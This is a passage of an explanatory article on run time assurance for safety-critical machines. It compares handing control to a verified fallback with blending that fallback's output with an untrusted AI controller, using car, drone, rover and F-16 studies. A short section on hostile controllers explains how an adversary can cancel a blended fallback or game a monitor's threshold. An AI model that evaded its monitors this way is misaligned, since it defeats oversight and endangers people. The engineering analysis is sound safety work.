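# Switching to a trusted fallback or mixing its output with an untrusted AI's

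## The untrusted controller, the monitor and the fallback

In run time assurance, a capable but unproven controller operates a machine while a simpler safeguard watches it and steps in before harm occurs. The unproven controller may be a neural network, a large piece of software or a human. Engineers have built such safeguards into aircraft, road vehicles, walking robots and spacecraft, usually because they want the capable controller's performance but cannot verify the controller to the required standard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that designers in commercial aviation must show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and that the complexity of learning systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

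Their article opens with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

That system took control away completely, though in principle it could have done something milder. When a safeguard flags a proposed action, it can hand the machine over to the simple controller, mix the outputs of the two controllers, or change the action only as far as safety requires. Each response has its own body of research, and the three can lead to very different outcomes from the same starting point.

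### A car, an obstacle and two programs

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle. An unverified AI proposes an acceleration several times a second. A second program, simple enough for engineers to have checked it thoroughly, only brakes, at 6 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this kind of arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

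The *state* of the car is the set of numbers needed to predict what happens next, here its distance from the obstacle and its speed. The *action* is the acceleration for the next moment. The AI is the *untrusted controller*, and the braking program is the *trusted fallback*. The *monitor* judges each proposed action and decides whether to intervene. Engineering papers also call the untrusted controller the primary, advanced, complex or high-performance controller, and the fallback the backup, baseline or safety controller.

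A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is about 33 metres at 20 m/s and 6 m/s². If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the fallback can still stop the car with almost 7 metres to spare. At 30 metres nothing has gone wrong yet, but the car will hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s whatever any program does. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints now, and *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The car at 30 metres is in an admissible state that is not recoverable. Recoverability also depends on the fallback, since a gentler program that braked at 3 m/s² would need 67 metres to stop.

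Monitors make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an intervention against an acceptable action, such as emergency braking when the obstacle is still 200 metres away and the AI has proposed a slight acceleration. A *miss* is an unsafe action that the monitor allows. For example, if the car is 34 metres from the obstacle and the monitor lets the AI accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car will then be 32 metres away but need 34 metres to stop.

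The acceptable rate of each kind of error depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 system, where an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts a mission and the tolerable rate of false alarms is very low, with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is the serious error and a needless reopening matters little. Both errors matter in cars. In 2021 UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets many vehicle standards, amended its emergency braking rules to require systems to avoid braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision.

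### The weight on the untrusted output

Most of the responses in this field fit one formula:

u = λ·u_untrusted + (1 − λ)·u_trusted

Here u is the action the machine carries out, and λ is the weight on the untrusted output, a number between 0 and 1. The AI has full control when λ = 1, and the fallback has full control when λ = 0, which is a *hard switch*. Any value in between is a *blend*. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) writes the classical switching design this way, with a pair of weights that jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when danger approaches.

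If the obstacle is 40 metres away and the AI keeps proposing +2 m/s², a hard switch applies −6 m/s² and stops the car after 33 metres. A blend with λ = 0.5 applies −2 m/s² and needs 100 metres to stop the car, so the car hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s. With a constant weight, the car stops before the obstacle only if λ is below 1/8. This doesn't show that blending is worse in general, because the result depends on when the monitor acts. If it acted with 120 metres of road left, the λ = 0.5 blend would stop the car in time, and far more comfortably than the hard switch.

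The *smallest correction* selects the allowed action closest to the one the AI proposed, rather than using a weight fixed in advance. If a car can only speed up or slow down, and the fallback's own action is allowed, the result is always a mix of the two proposals for some value of λ. If the car can also steer, this may not hold, because the closest allowed action may not lie on the line between the two proposals.

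### Four things that go by the name of mixing

Mixing most often means averaging two numerical actions, as in the formula, which requires actions that can be added and multiplied. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case where that fails: if a person commands "up" and the machine commands "right", no available command is the average of the two. Its solution is to average probabilities, so the robot goes up with some probability and right otherwise.

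That is a *random mixture*, and it behaves very differently from a blend even when the average acceleration is the same. If a fair coin is tossed once at 40 metres to decide which program drives, the acceleration averages −2 m/s² over many runs, as in the half-and-half blend, but no car brakes at that rate. Half of the cars stop safely and the rest hit the obstacle at nearly 24 m/s, whereas a car driven by the blend always hits it, but at a lower speed.

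In other designs, the weight shifts over time until the fallback has full control. Hobbs and colleagues explain that abrupt changes of command can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable, and that one remedy is to interpolate between the two controllers as the machine nears the edge of its safe region. But the car then takes longer to stop. If λ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over one second while the AI still proposes +2 m/s², the car needs about 47 metres to stop instead of 33. A gradual handover can therefore be safe, but it has to begin earlier.

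Mixing can also mean that one controller runs some parts of the machine and the other runs the rest. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) cites an earlier proposal in which a robot controls the orientation of a cylinder while a person pushes it into a socket. In the car, the AI might steer while the fallback brakes. Their outputs are not averaged, but they still affect each other because hard braking and hard steering use the same tyre grip. Because of such interactions, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that giving each component an independent safeguard does not secure the whole system.

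A single robot can combine several ways of sharing control. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a person uses a gamepad to correct a robot arm run by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAPS* tests a complete takeover by the person, an equal blend of the two commands, and a blend weighted by how closely the commands' directions match. In the weighted blend, the network's command gets over 99 percent of the weight when the two fully agree, half when they are at right angles, and almost none when they are opposed. In every version, the gripper's commands are not averaged but follow a separate rule that favours the person's latest choice. *BlenDAgger* (2026), another robot-learning system, also takes into account how uncertain the network is and how strongly the person pushes the controls.

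### Mistakes, missing proof and hostility

People distrust a controller for different reasons, and a response that suits one reason may be a poor answer to another.

The mildest reason to distrust the controller is that it makes mistakes. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a neural network can fail: it errs on inputs unlike its training data, small malicious changes to an image can fool it, and its answers may arrive late. (At 20 m/s, a car travels two metres in a tenth of a second.) If the mistakes are occasional and unintentional, even a flagged output probably contains useful information. Keeping some of it can reduce error, since the average of two estimates with independent errors of equal size has half the variance of either. This argument applies only partly to the car, because the braking program is deliberately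 cautious and so its output is not a noisy estimate of the best acceleration.

A controller may also be good but unproven. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items without adding, deleting or altering any, check that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The output is correct however bad the fast program is, so they don't need to estimate its error rate, and averaging the two lists would make no sense. Physical control is harder because often no test can tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead tests whether the command would keep the system within a safe margin, and accepts it if so, even though it may not be correct.

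The third possibility is that the controller is hostile, either because an attacker has taken it over or because it pursues ends of its own. *S3A* (2012) applies a switching safeguard to malware that has infected the complex controller. If the outputs are blended instead, an adversary that knows λ = 0.5 can output +6 m/s² to cancel the fallback's −6, and the car continues at 20 m/s. This works even though the engine could never produce such an acceleration, because the outputs are blended before the command reaches the engine. Capping proposals at +2 m/s² would let the car brake, but it still could not stop within 40 metres. A hard switch prevents this cancellation, but the adversary can still exploit the monitor by staying just inside its threshold or by setting off false alarms.

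### Two traditions from one university

The switching approach goes back to the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. In a Simplex system, a verified monitor passes control from an unverified controller to a verified one before the system becomes unsafe. The researchers first aimed to solve the problem of factory and defence software that nobody dared to upgrade. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an "upgrade paradox" in critical systems, which often ran several copies of a program and took a majority vote. Upgrading a minority of the copies improves nothing because the old copies outvote them, but once a majority are upgraded, a single bug in the new version brings the system down.

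Their alternative was to run different programs that meet the same basic requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. To demonstrate it, they balanced an inverted pendulum by computer and invited the audience to insert arbitrary bugs in the control software. They reported that control could improve but not degrade. They also distinguished errors from attacks from the start. Their three-computer design tolerates any number of errors in the complex control software, but it tolerates malicious attempts only if they stay within one computer. The Software Engineering Institute's *A Technical History of the SEI* (2016) summarises the principle, which is to "use, but not depend on" components that nobody can fully verify, and lists the F-22 and F-35 fighters among its applications.

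Policy blending came out of robotics in the 2010s, also at Carnegie Mellon, but had a different purpose. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Dragan and Srinivasa wanted to help people who operate robot arms through clumsy interfaces, so they combined the user's input U with the robot's prediction P of what the user intended, as (1 − α)U + αP. This is the formula above with different letters, but neither the user nor the robot is a verified fallback. The user knows the goal but controls the arm poorly, while the robot moves well but may have guessed the wrong goal. A weight chosen to help them work together does not guarantee safety, and evidence that people like blended assistance does not by itself show that blending would stop the car.

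### What the choice depends on

Averaging two safe actions does no immediate harm if every action between them is also safe, but this condition often fails. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety is a property of a machine together with its controller. A proof that the machine is safe when the fallback has sole control therefore does not cover a mixture in which the fallback has half the weight.

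A car that comes to a full stop at every false alarm is safe but close to useless, so a softer response may be worth some risk if the monitor is often wrong and the obstacle is usually far away. Designers should measure, rather than assume, how often the monitor errs, in which direction, and how much performance is lost while a weaker controller is in charge. The trade-off also changes if the AI can take the intervention rule into account when choosing its outputs. For a system that produces sentences instead of accelerations, it is not obvious what averaging two outputs would mean.

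## The case for handing over completely

With a hard switch, engineers can prove that a machine is safe without analysing the AI. They need a verified fallback and a verified monitor, and the switch has to happen while the fallback can still bring the machine to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but the safeguard determines whether they reach the machine. The fallback doesn't have to match the AI's abilities. For example, a program that only brakes can stop a car in time, even though it could never get the car to its destination.

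Every recoverable state is safe, and if the fallback acts from one, the next state is also recoverable. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call an action recoverable if it too leads to a recoverable state. The monitor lets the AI's action through only if it is recoverable, and otherwise the fallback acts. Either way, the next state is recoverable, so a machine that starts in a recoverable state never leaves the recoverable states. This proof doesn't depend on how the AI chose its action, so it covers a hostile AI as well as an error-prone one, provided the AI cannot tamper with the monitor or the fallback.

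Advocates of Simplex want a complete handover because the same proof holds only if the fallback's own action reaches the machine. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compare the alternatives and choose Simplex for robots with little computing power. They consider blends hard to certify, since two control laws can cancel each other or bring the machine to rest where neither would alone. Small corrections usually require the machine to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the solver may fail or finish too late.

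### Where the car has to switch

The car's stopping distance of 33.3 metres assumes that the brakes act at once. Suppose instead that half a second passes while the monitor completes its check and the brakes build up pressure. The car covers another 10 metres in that time, so the monitor must act at 43.3 metres or earlier:

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

If the monitor waits until 40 metres, only 30 metres of road remain when the brakes start to work, and the car can no longer stop in time.

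Slower monitoring or a weaker fallback moves the switching point further from the obstacle. For a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s, the distances are:

| Delay before braking | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 35.3 m | 52.0 m | 68.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 43.3 m | 60.0 m | 76.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 53.3 m | 70.0 m | 86.7 m |

These figures are too optimistic if the AI can accelerate during the delay. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second brings the car to 21 m/s and moves the switching point from 43.3 to 47 metres. A monitor designed without any assumptions about the AI has to use the larger distance.

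Phan and colleagues apply the same braking formula to a small simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 m/s among obstacles. Ten times a second, their monitor simulates the next step and checks whether the rover could still stop 20 centimetres short of the nearest obstacle. Braking from top speed takes another 20 centimetres, and they add 1 centimetre for objects that protrude between the sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. When an action's outcome is uncertain, they suggest computing every state the machine could reach in one step and switching to the fallback if any is unrecoverable.

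### Working out which states are recoverable

The car is an easy case because one formula gives the answer. For most machines, engineers have to estimate the set of recoverable states and err on the small side, because the proof fails if the set includes a state from which the fallback cannot recover. Leaving out recoverable states makes the monitor intervene earlier than it needs to.

When the machine's behaviour and its safety limits are both linear, a standard optimisation method yields a fallback and a switching rule together. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, write that no comparably direct method exists for nonlinear systems, and that this has kept classical Simplex from spreading. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.)

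Engineers can still approximate the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. One way is to find a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls while the fallback is in charge. If the machine starts in the region where this quantity is below a certain level, it stays there. Nesti and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum, and their region was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the four dimensions of the pendulum's angles and speeds. They tested it by sampling states on its boundary while varying their model's parameters by 5 percent, and found none from which the fallback failed. They note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

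Another way is to run the fallback from many starting points and record what happens. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path on a pavement two metres wide. They simulated each of 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. They counted a run as a recovery if the robot came within 10 centimetres of the path and stayed there for 1.5 seconds.

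Simulations cover only the cases someone tries. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach under any allowed disturbance. At each step, the calculation encloses this set in a simple shape that is always slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. The predicted set can then touch an obstacle that the real machine would have missed.

Some systems do this analysis while the machine is running, so they can ignore situations that aren't currently relevant. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a one-tenth-scale racing car computes the region it could reach over a short horizon and switches to the fallback if that region overlaps an obstacle or another car's predicted region. The prediction assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent that swerves. Jäger and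 colleagues conclude in their 2026 comparison that precise methods of analyzing nonlinear machines are usually too slow to run on board.

All of these methods need a good model of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers have such models for pendulums, aircraft and wheeled robots, but not for every system people might want an AI to control.

### A stored plan in place of a verified fallback

Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues developed at Stony Brook University, removes the need to verify the fallback. Both controllers can be neural networks that sometimes fail. Safety rests on a plan that the monitor has already checked and keeps in reserve. Each step works as follows:

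1. The AI proposes one command.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan that begins with the AI's command and continues with commands meant to keep the machine safe.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If every state along the way is admissible, and the machine could repeat the last command forever without harm, the plan replaces the stored one.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
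5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from it.

Suppose the car is 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, its brakes act at once, and every tenth of a second the AI proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The first plan is to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a halt. After the acceleration the car would be 37.99 metres away and need 34.00 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts. It also accepts the second proposal, which leaves 35.96 metres of road and a stopping distance of 34.68. The third would leave 33.91 metres of road, but the car would need 35.36 to stop, so the monitor rejects it. The car then follows the rest of the stored plan, which is only braking, and stops with 1.28 metres to spare.

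Mehmood and colleagues call a plan *permanently safe* if the machine stays in admissible states while it follows the plan and then repeats the last command indefinitely. They prove that if the machine starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans, the machine is always safe, whatever the AI and the fallback produce.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. By assumption, the stored plan is permanently safe at the start. If it is permanently safe at some step, the monitor either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. The machine then carries out the plan's first command, which leads to an admissible state, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from that state. So the stored plan is permanently safe at the next step, and therefore at every step.

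Engineers still have to supply the first plan, but Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that this is much easier than building a controller that works from every state the AI might reach. For a robot at rest, the first plan can be to stay where it is. For a group of aircraft, it was to fly in clockwise circles forever.

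A monitor could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every proposal. The same objection applies to classical Simplex, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* credits it to Bak and colleagues: a safe switching rule is easy to design, because it can always choose the fallback. Mehmood and colleagues answer with a second theorem, on *transparency*. The machine carries out the AI's command at every step if three conditions hold:

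- Every command the AI proposes is recoverable, meaning that some permanently safe plan exists from the state it leads to.
- The fallback finds a permanently safe plan beginning with the AI's command whenever there is one.
- The monitor accepts every permanently safe plan, as well as rejecting all others.

The last two conditions are demanding, and real components will not fully meet them. But the theorems show that a poor fallback in Black-Box Simplex makes the machine less useful without making it less safe, whereas in classical Simplex an error in the fallback can cause an accident.

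Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance table of several hundred gigabytes. Its designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft, and its turn commands did not allow for the time an F-16 needs to roll before it turns. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the planes formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and the smallest distance between them was 1,500.5 feet.

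In a test with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan that would have sent two of them across each other's paths. The monitor rejected it and the stored plan kept the robots apart. Twelve robots also crossed a circle without colliding, although the monitor overrode the AI ten times. (In more crowded tests, Sheikhi and colleagues found that the robots could get stuck switching back and forth, and they reduced the problem by overriding only some robots.)

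Speed may be a harder problem than these results suggest. The checks for the seven robots took about two milliseconds, but the simulation of each aircraft ran only 55 times faster than real time. If a computer simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, looking 30 seconds ahead takes about eight seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. A late check would not cause a collision, because the aircraft would follow the stored plan, but the AI would never fly them if every check were late.

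### Giving control back

If the braking program stops the car and then keeps control, the car never moves again. According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex systems worked much like this, disabling the AI after one unrecoverable action until a person turned it back on. That is tolerable for a faulty software upgrade, which the architecture was first built to catch, but not for a neural network that errs occasionally but otherwise performs well.

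If the AI regained control as soon as its next action was recoverable, the two controllers might alternate at every step, which can destabilise a machine even if each is stable alone. Neural Simplex, built by Phan and colleagues, therefore uses a stricter condition for returning control to the AI than for taking it away. The rover's fallback takes over 41 centimetres from an obstacle when the rover is at top speed, and the network regains control only at 81 centimetres. In other tests, the monitor simulates the network's behaviour for several steps and returns control only if no new intervention would follow.

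Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing actions, a simulation predicts their results, and unrecoverable actions earn a large penalty. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network on 1,000 new runs without the safeguard. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test shows little about how the network would do elsewhere.

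Phan and colleagues' second case was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can take insulin back out of the body, so the fallback can only turn off the pump, and the monitor has to act well before blood sugar gets too low. The initial network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one in none. They had deliberately trained the initial network badly, so the improvement looks larger than it would have with a better one.

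How the network learns from an override also matters. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. When the researchers instead penalised the network's own action, the trained networks proposed none. Training on only the corrected actions apparently doesn't teach a network which of its own actions to avoid.

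Repeated handovers can also keep a machine from finishing its task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) addresses this with a score that is zero at the goal and higher elsewhere. A bad action can raise the score before the fallback takes over. The monitor returns control only after the fallback has lowered the score by more than any bad action can raise it. If the score starts at 100, a bad action adds at most 3, and the fallback must remove at least 5, then each cycle lowers the score by at least 2, and the fallback takes over at most 51 times.

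A simulated robot reached the goal in all 20 runs with this rule and in 18 of 20 without it. In the other two runs, the supervisor stopped because its rules allowed no next action, so the counts reflect the supervisor's stopping rules as well as how the robot moved. The learned controller and the fallback each succeeded in all 20 runs alone, but that does not show that the fallback can recover from every state the learned controller might leave the robot in. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also ran 24 trials on a 6,000-kilogram robot, in which the fallback took control eight times and returned it each time. They say they have not verified that the physical robot meets the theorem's conditions.

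### How much the AI still contributes

The 2025 delivery robot provides practical evidence on the objection that a safe monitor could leave the AI out, and the evidence is not very favourable to Simplex. Jäger and colleagues trained one controller fully by reinforcement learning and stopped training another early to make it unsafe. The fallback steered towards a point one metre ahead and drove at up to 0.5 m/s. On a track with sharp corners, the half-trained controller strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path and the fully trained one up to 1.375 metres, both beyond the one-metre limit. Under Simplex, the largest deviations were 0.936 and 0.708 metres, both within the limit.

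But the robot became much slower. The half-trained controller averaged 0.805 m/s alone and 0.500 m/s under Simplex, while the fallback alone averaged 0.490 m/s. The fully trained controller slowed from 0.730 to 0.492 m/s. On this track, the robot was hardly faster under Simplex than with the fallback alone. On a gentler curve, the fully trained controller drove at almost the same speed with and without Simplex, about 0.54 m/s, because the monitor rarely intervened.

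Two design choices account for much of the loss. The estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and each time the fallback took over, it kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the length of the longest recovery in the simulations. Jäger and colleagues change both in the 2026 system. They compute the recoverable states in advance for many narrow ranges of path curvature, and the robot uses only the ranges that match the path ahead, so it no longer has to prepare for a sharp left bend while it is on a straight. They also provide several fallbacks and let the AI continue as long as any of them could recover. The AI regains control as soon as the robot is well inside a region of proven stability. In tests that included a physical robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

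### The model, the deadline and the trusted software

The 2025 robot also shows that a guarantee can fail in practice. According to the 1.19 million simulations, the fallback should never have let the robot get more than 0.681 metres from the path, but it got 0.936 metres away because the track had sharper corners than the random paths in the analysis. The robot stayed within the one-metre limit because of a margin that was not meant to be used up.

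Real-time deadlines can lead engineers to skip part of the proof. Nesti and colleagues explain that their pendulum's monitor should predict the state one step ahead, since a bad command could carry the pendulum straight past the boundary. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and they never saw the problem occur. The complete exchange with the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. The monitor also hands over if the network's answer is late.

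The fallback and monitor have to keep working when the AI's software crashes or an attacker controls it. The same design uses a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to separate the network from a trusted side that holds the monitor, fallback and motor controls. Nesti and colleagues also used this design on a rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the speed that the network requested. The trusted side capped the speed near walls, and the rover completed its course. They acknowledge that this attack was mild. The safeguard also limits the rover's speed in two outer zones before stopping it in a third, so it is not purely a hard switch.

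The monitor also needs accurate information about the machine's state. If it does not detect an obstacle, even a perfect braking program is useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, the software that interprets sensor data.

Suppose engineers did all their proofs for the car assuming that its brakes deliver 6 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4. The monitor acts at 43.3 metres, the brakes engage with 33.3 metres left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both did what the engineers verified. A monitor designed for the wet road would act at 60 metres, and on dry days it would take control almost 17 metres earlier than necessary.

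## The case for overriding only in part

On dry days, the wet-road monitor takes control almost 17 metres too early. This would matter much less if the intervention were mild. Supporters of partial overrides argue that a hard switch discards a command that may have been nearly acceptable and replaces it with one designed for the worst case.

Engineers can override an AI only in part, either by gradually shifting weight from its output to the fallback's as the danger grows or by making the smallest correction needed. In the examples below, the car's brakes act instantly and the AI keeps proposing to accelerate at 1 m/s².

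### Weights learned by trial and error

A sudden change of command can do harm even when both commands are safe. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* cites an example from Bak and colleagues in which a pacemaker switches controllers and the patient's heart rate jumps from 65 to 120 beats a minute, which can cause dizziness.

The researchers, at Vanderbilt University, therefore let λ change in small steps and used reinforcement learning to set it. They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track. The untrusted controller was a neural network that steered from camera images. The fallback was an image-processing program that detected the lane lines and output one of three steering angles: straight ahead, 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right. The car steered by the weighted average of the two controllers' outputs.

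The learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, and it updates the estimates from experience. Here an action could raise or lower λ by 0.05 and make the car slightly faster or slower. The reward at each step was:

reward = speed × (1 − deviation)

The deviation was 0 if the camera saw both lane lines and 1/2 if it saw only one, with a large penalty if it saw neither. This formula trades safety against speed, since driving at 0.6 m/s with one line in view earns the same reward as driving at 0.3 m/s in the middle of the track.

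The program learned to give the network a weight of about 0.95 on straights, 0.85 near curves and 0.80 in curves. If the network steered 30 degrees left while the fallback steered 30 degrees right, a weight of 0.80 would still turn the wheels 18 degrees left. The learned weights therefore offer little protection against a network that is badly wrong.

With these weights, the car left the track 60 percent less often than with the network alone. It averaged about 0.4 m/s, while each controller alone averaged between 0.29 and 0.39 m/s. (The 0.4 m/s in the paper's abstract is the car's total speed, though the wording could be read as a gain of that size.) The blend took longer to compute, about 130 milliseconds per decision instead of 80.

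The experiment doesn't show that blending is better than switching, because the researchers didn't test a hard switch. They compared the learned weights with each controller alone and with a fixed blend, which gave the network a weight of 0.8 whenever the two controllers disagreed strongly. They also ran the comparison on the same track where the program had learned its weights. A hard switch might have done badly here, since the fallback was unreliable in curves at speeds above 0.35 m/s. Over ten laps at 0.65 m/s, the fallback left the track ten times in the curves, and the network did so eight times. Blending probably helped because the two controllers made different mistakes.

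The researchers limit their method to soft constraints, which are rules that a system may break but incurs a penalty for breaking. Staying on an indoor track is one example. They leave hard constraints, which usually include avoiding a collision, to future work.

### Weights that depend on the remaining margin

A gradual blend can come with a safety guarantee if λ depends on how close the machine is to the edge of its recoverable states. Let h measure this margin, so that h is positive inside the recoverable states, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the car, h can be the distance that would remain if the fallback braked to a halt now:

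h = d − v²/12

At 40 metres and 20 m/s, h is about 6.7 metres. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, set the weight on the untrusted command by the formula:

λ = 1 − exp(−β·h)

The rule treats any negative h as zero. The constant β determines how close to the edge the machine gets before the fallback has much influence. A rule of this kind, called a *regulation function*, must be continuous and must give the fallback full weight when h = 0.

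Suppose β is 0.1 per metre. At 200 metres from the obstacle, λ is almost exactly 1 and the AI drives undisturbed. At 40 metres, λ is 0.49 and the car brakes at 2.6 m/s². As the margin shrinks, λ falls towards 0 and the braking approaches 6 m/s². If the blend begins at 40 metres, the car stops about 9 centimetres from the obstacle. With β at 0.05 per metre, the car starts braking at 4 m/s² and stops about 79 centimetres away. With a constant weight of 0.49, it would not stop in time.

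The proof of safety, like the proof for a hard switch, doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its commands. A machine that moves continuously cannot leave the recoverable states without first reaching the edge, where h = 0. λ is 0 at the edge, so the fallback has full control and keeps the machine recoverable.

The guarantee depends on the fallback having full weight at the edge. If the AI kept a weight of even 5 percent there, the car would brake at 5.65 m/s² instead of 6. It would need 35.4 metres to stop but would be only 33.3 metres from the obstacle, so it would hit it at almost 5 m/s.

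As with a constant weight, engineers have to cap the AI's proposals. Half a metre from the edge, with β at 0.1, the AI still has a weight of about 5 percent, so a proposal of +100 m/s² would reduce the car's braking to less than 1 m/s².

### Tests on a drone and a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues used their rule to keep a racing drone inside an invisible box while a person flew it by remote control. The drone's margin has no simple formula, so a small onboard computer simulated the fallback 400 times a second. It recorded how close the simulated drone came to the walls and whether it had slowed below 0.1 m/s by the end. They used the smallest of these margins as h, and each calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds.

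In one test, the pilot flew towards a wall of the box at 104 km/h and kept trying to fly through it. The drone began to brake 15 metres from the wall and stopped 1.7 metres short. In another, the pilot sent no commands, to simulate a lost radio link, and the drone fell from 70 metres. It reached 60 km/h before the system stopped its fall 1.8 metres above the ground. The lower limit of the box was half a metre above the ground.

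In each of four further flights, the pilot approached the limits two to four times, and the drone never left the box. λ never reached 0, so the pilot always kept some control. This is consistent with the proof, because the drone always slowed down before it reached the edge.

A fallback that only stopped the drone might leave it at the wall, where λ is close to 0 and the pilot could no longer fly it away. Singletary and colleagues therefore designed the fallback to move the drone back from any wall that was too close. They also found that no single value of β suited both high and low speeds, so they divided h by the drone's speed towards the wall.

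Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a similar system on a modified F-16 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the system kept the jet within every set limit on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The researchers argue that switching completely to a cautious manoeuvre is too restrictive for machines that have to work close to their limits. The flights support the claim that a blend can enforce such limits, but a human pilot gave the commands throughout, and 14 scenarios are too few to establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires.

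Regulation functions work less well when a machine has to stay near the edge for a while. If a drone flies alongside a wall, λ is low, and the fallback resists motion along the wall as well as towards it. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* that the method can also cause a deadlock in which several drones block one another.

Their remedy is a more capable fallback. In their example, a heavy lorry must keep a long distance from the car in front if its only emergency response is to brake. If the fallback can change to an empty lane before braking, the lorry can follow more closely. They prove that adding such a manoeuvre never shrinks the set of recoverable states, provided the system can still use the original fallback alone.

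### The smallest correction

A blend can only produce commands between those of the two controllers. A *control barrier function* instead lets the monitor compute which actions are acceptable and choose the one closest to the AI's proposal.

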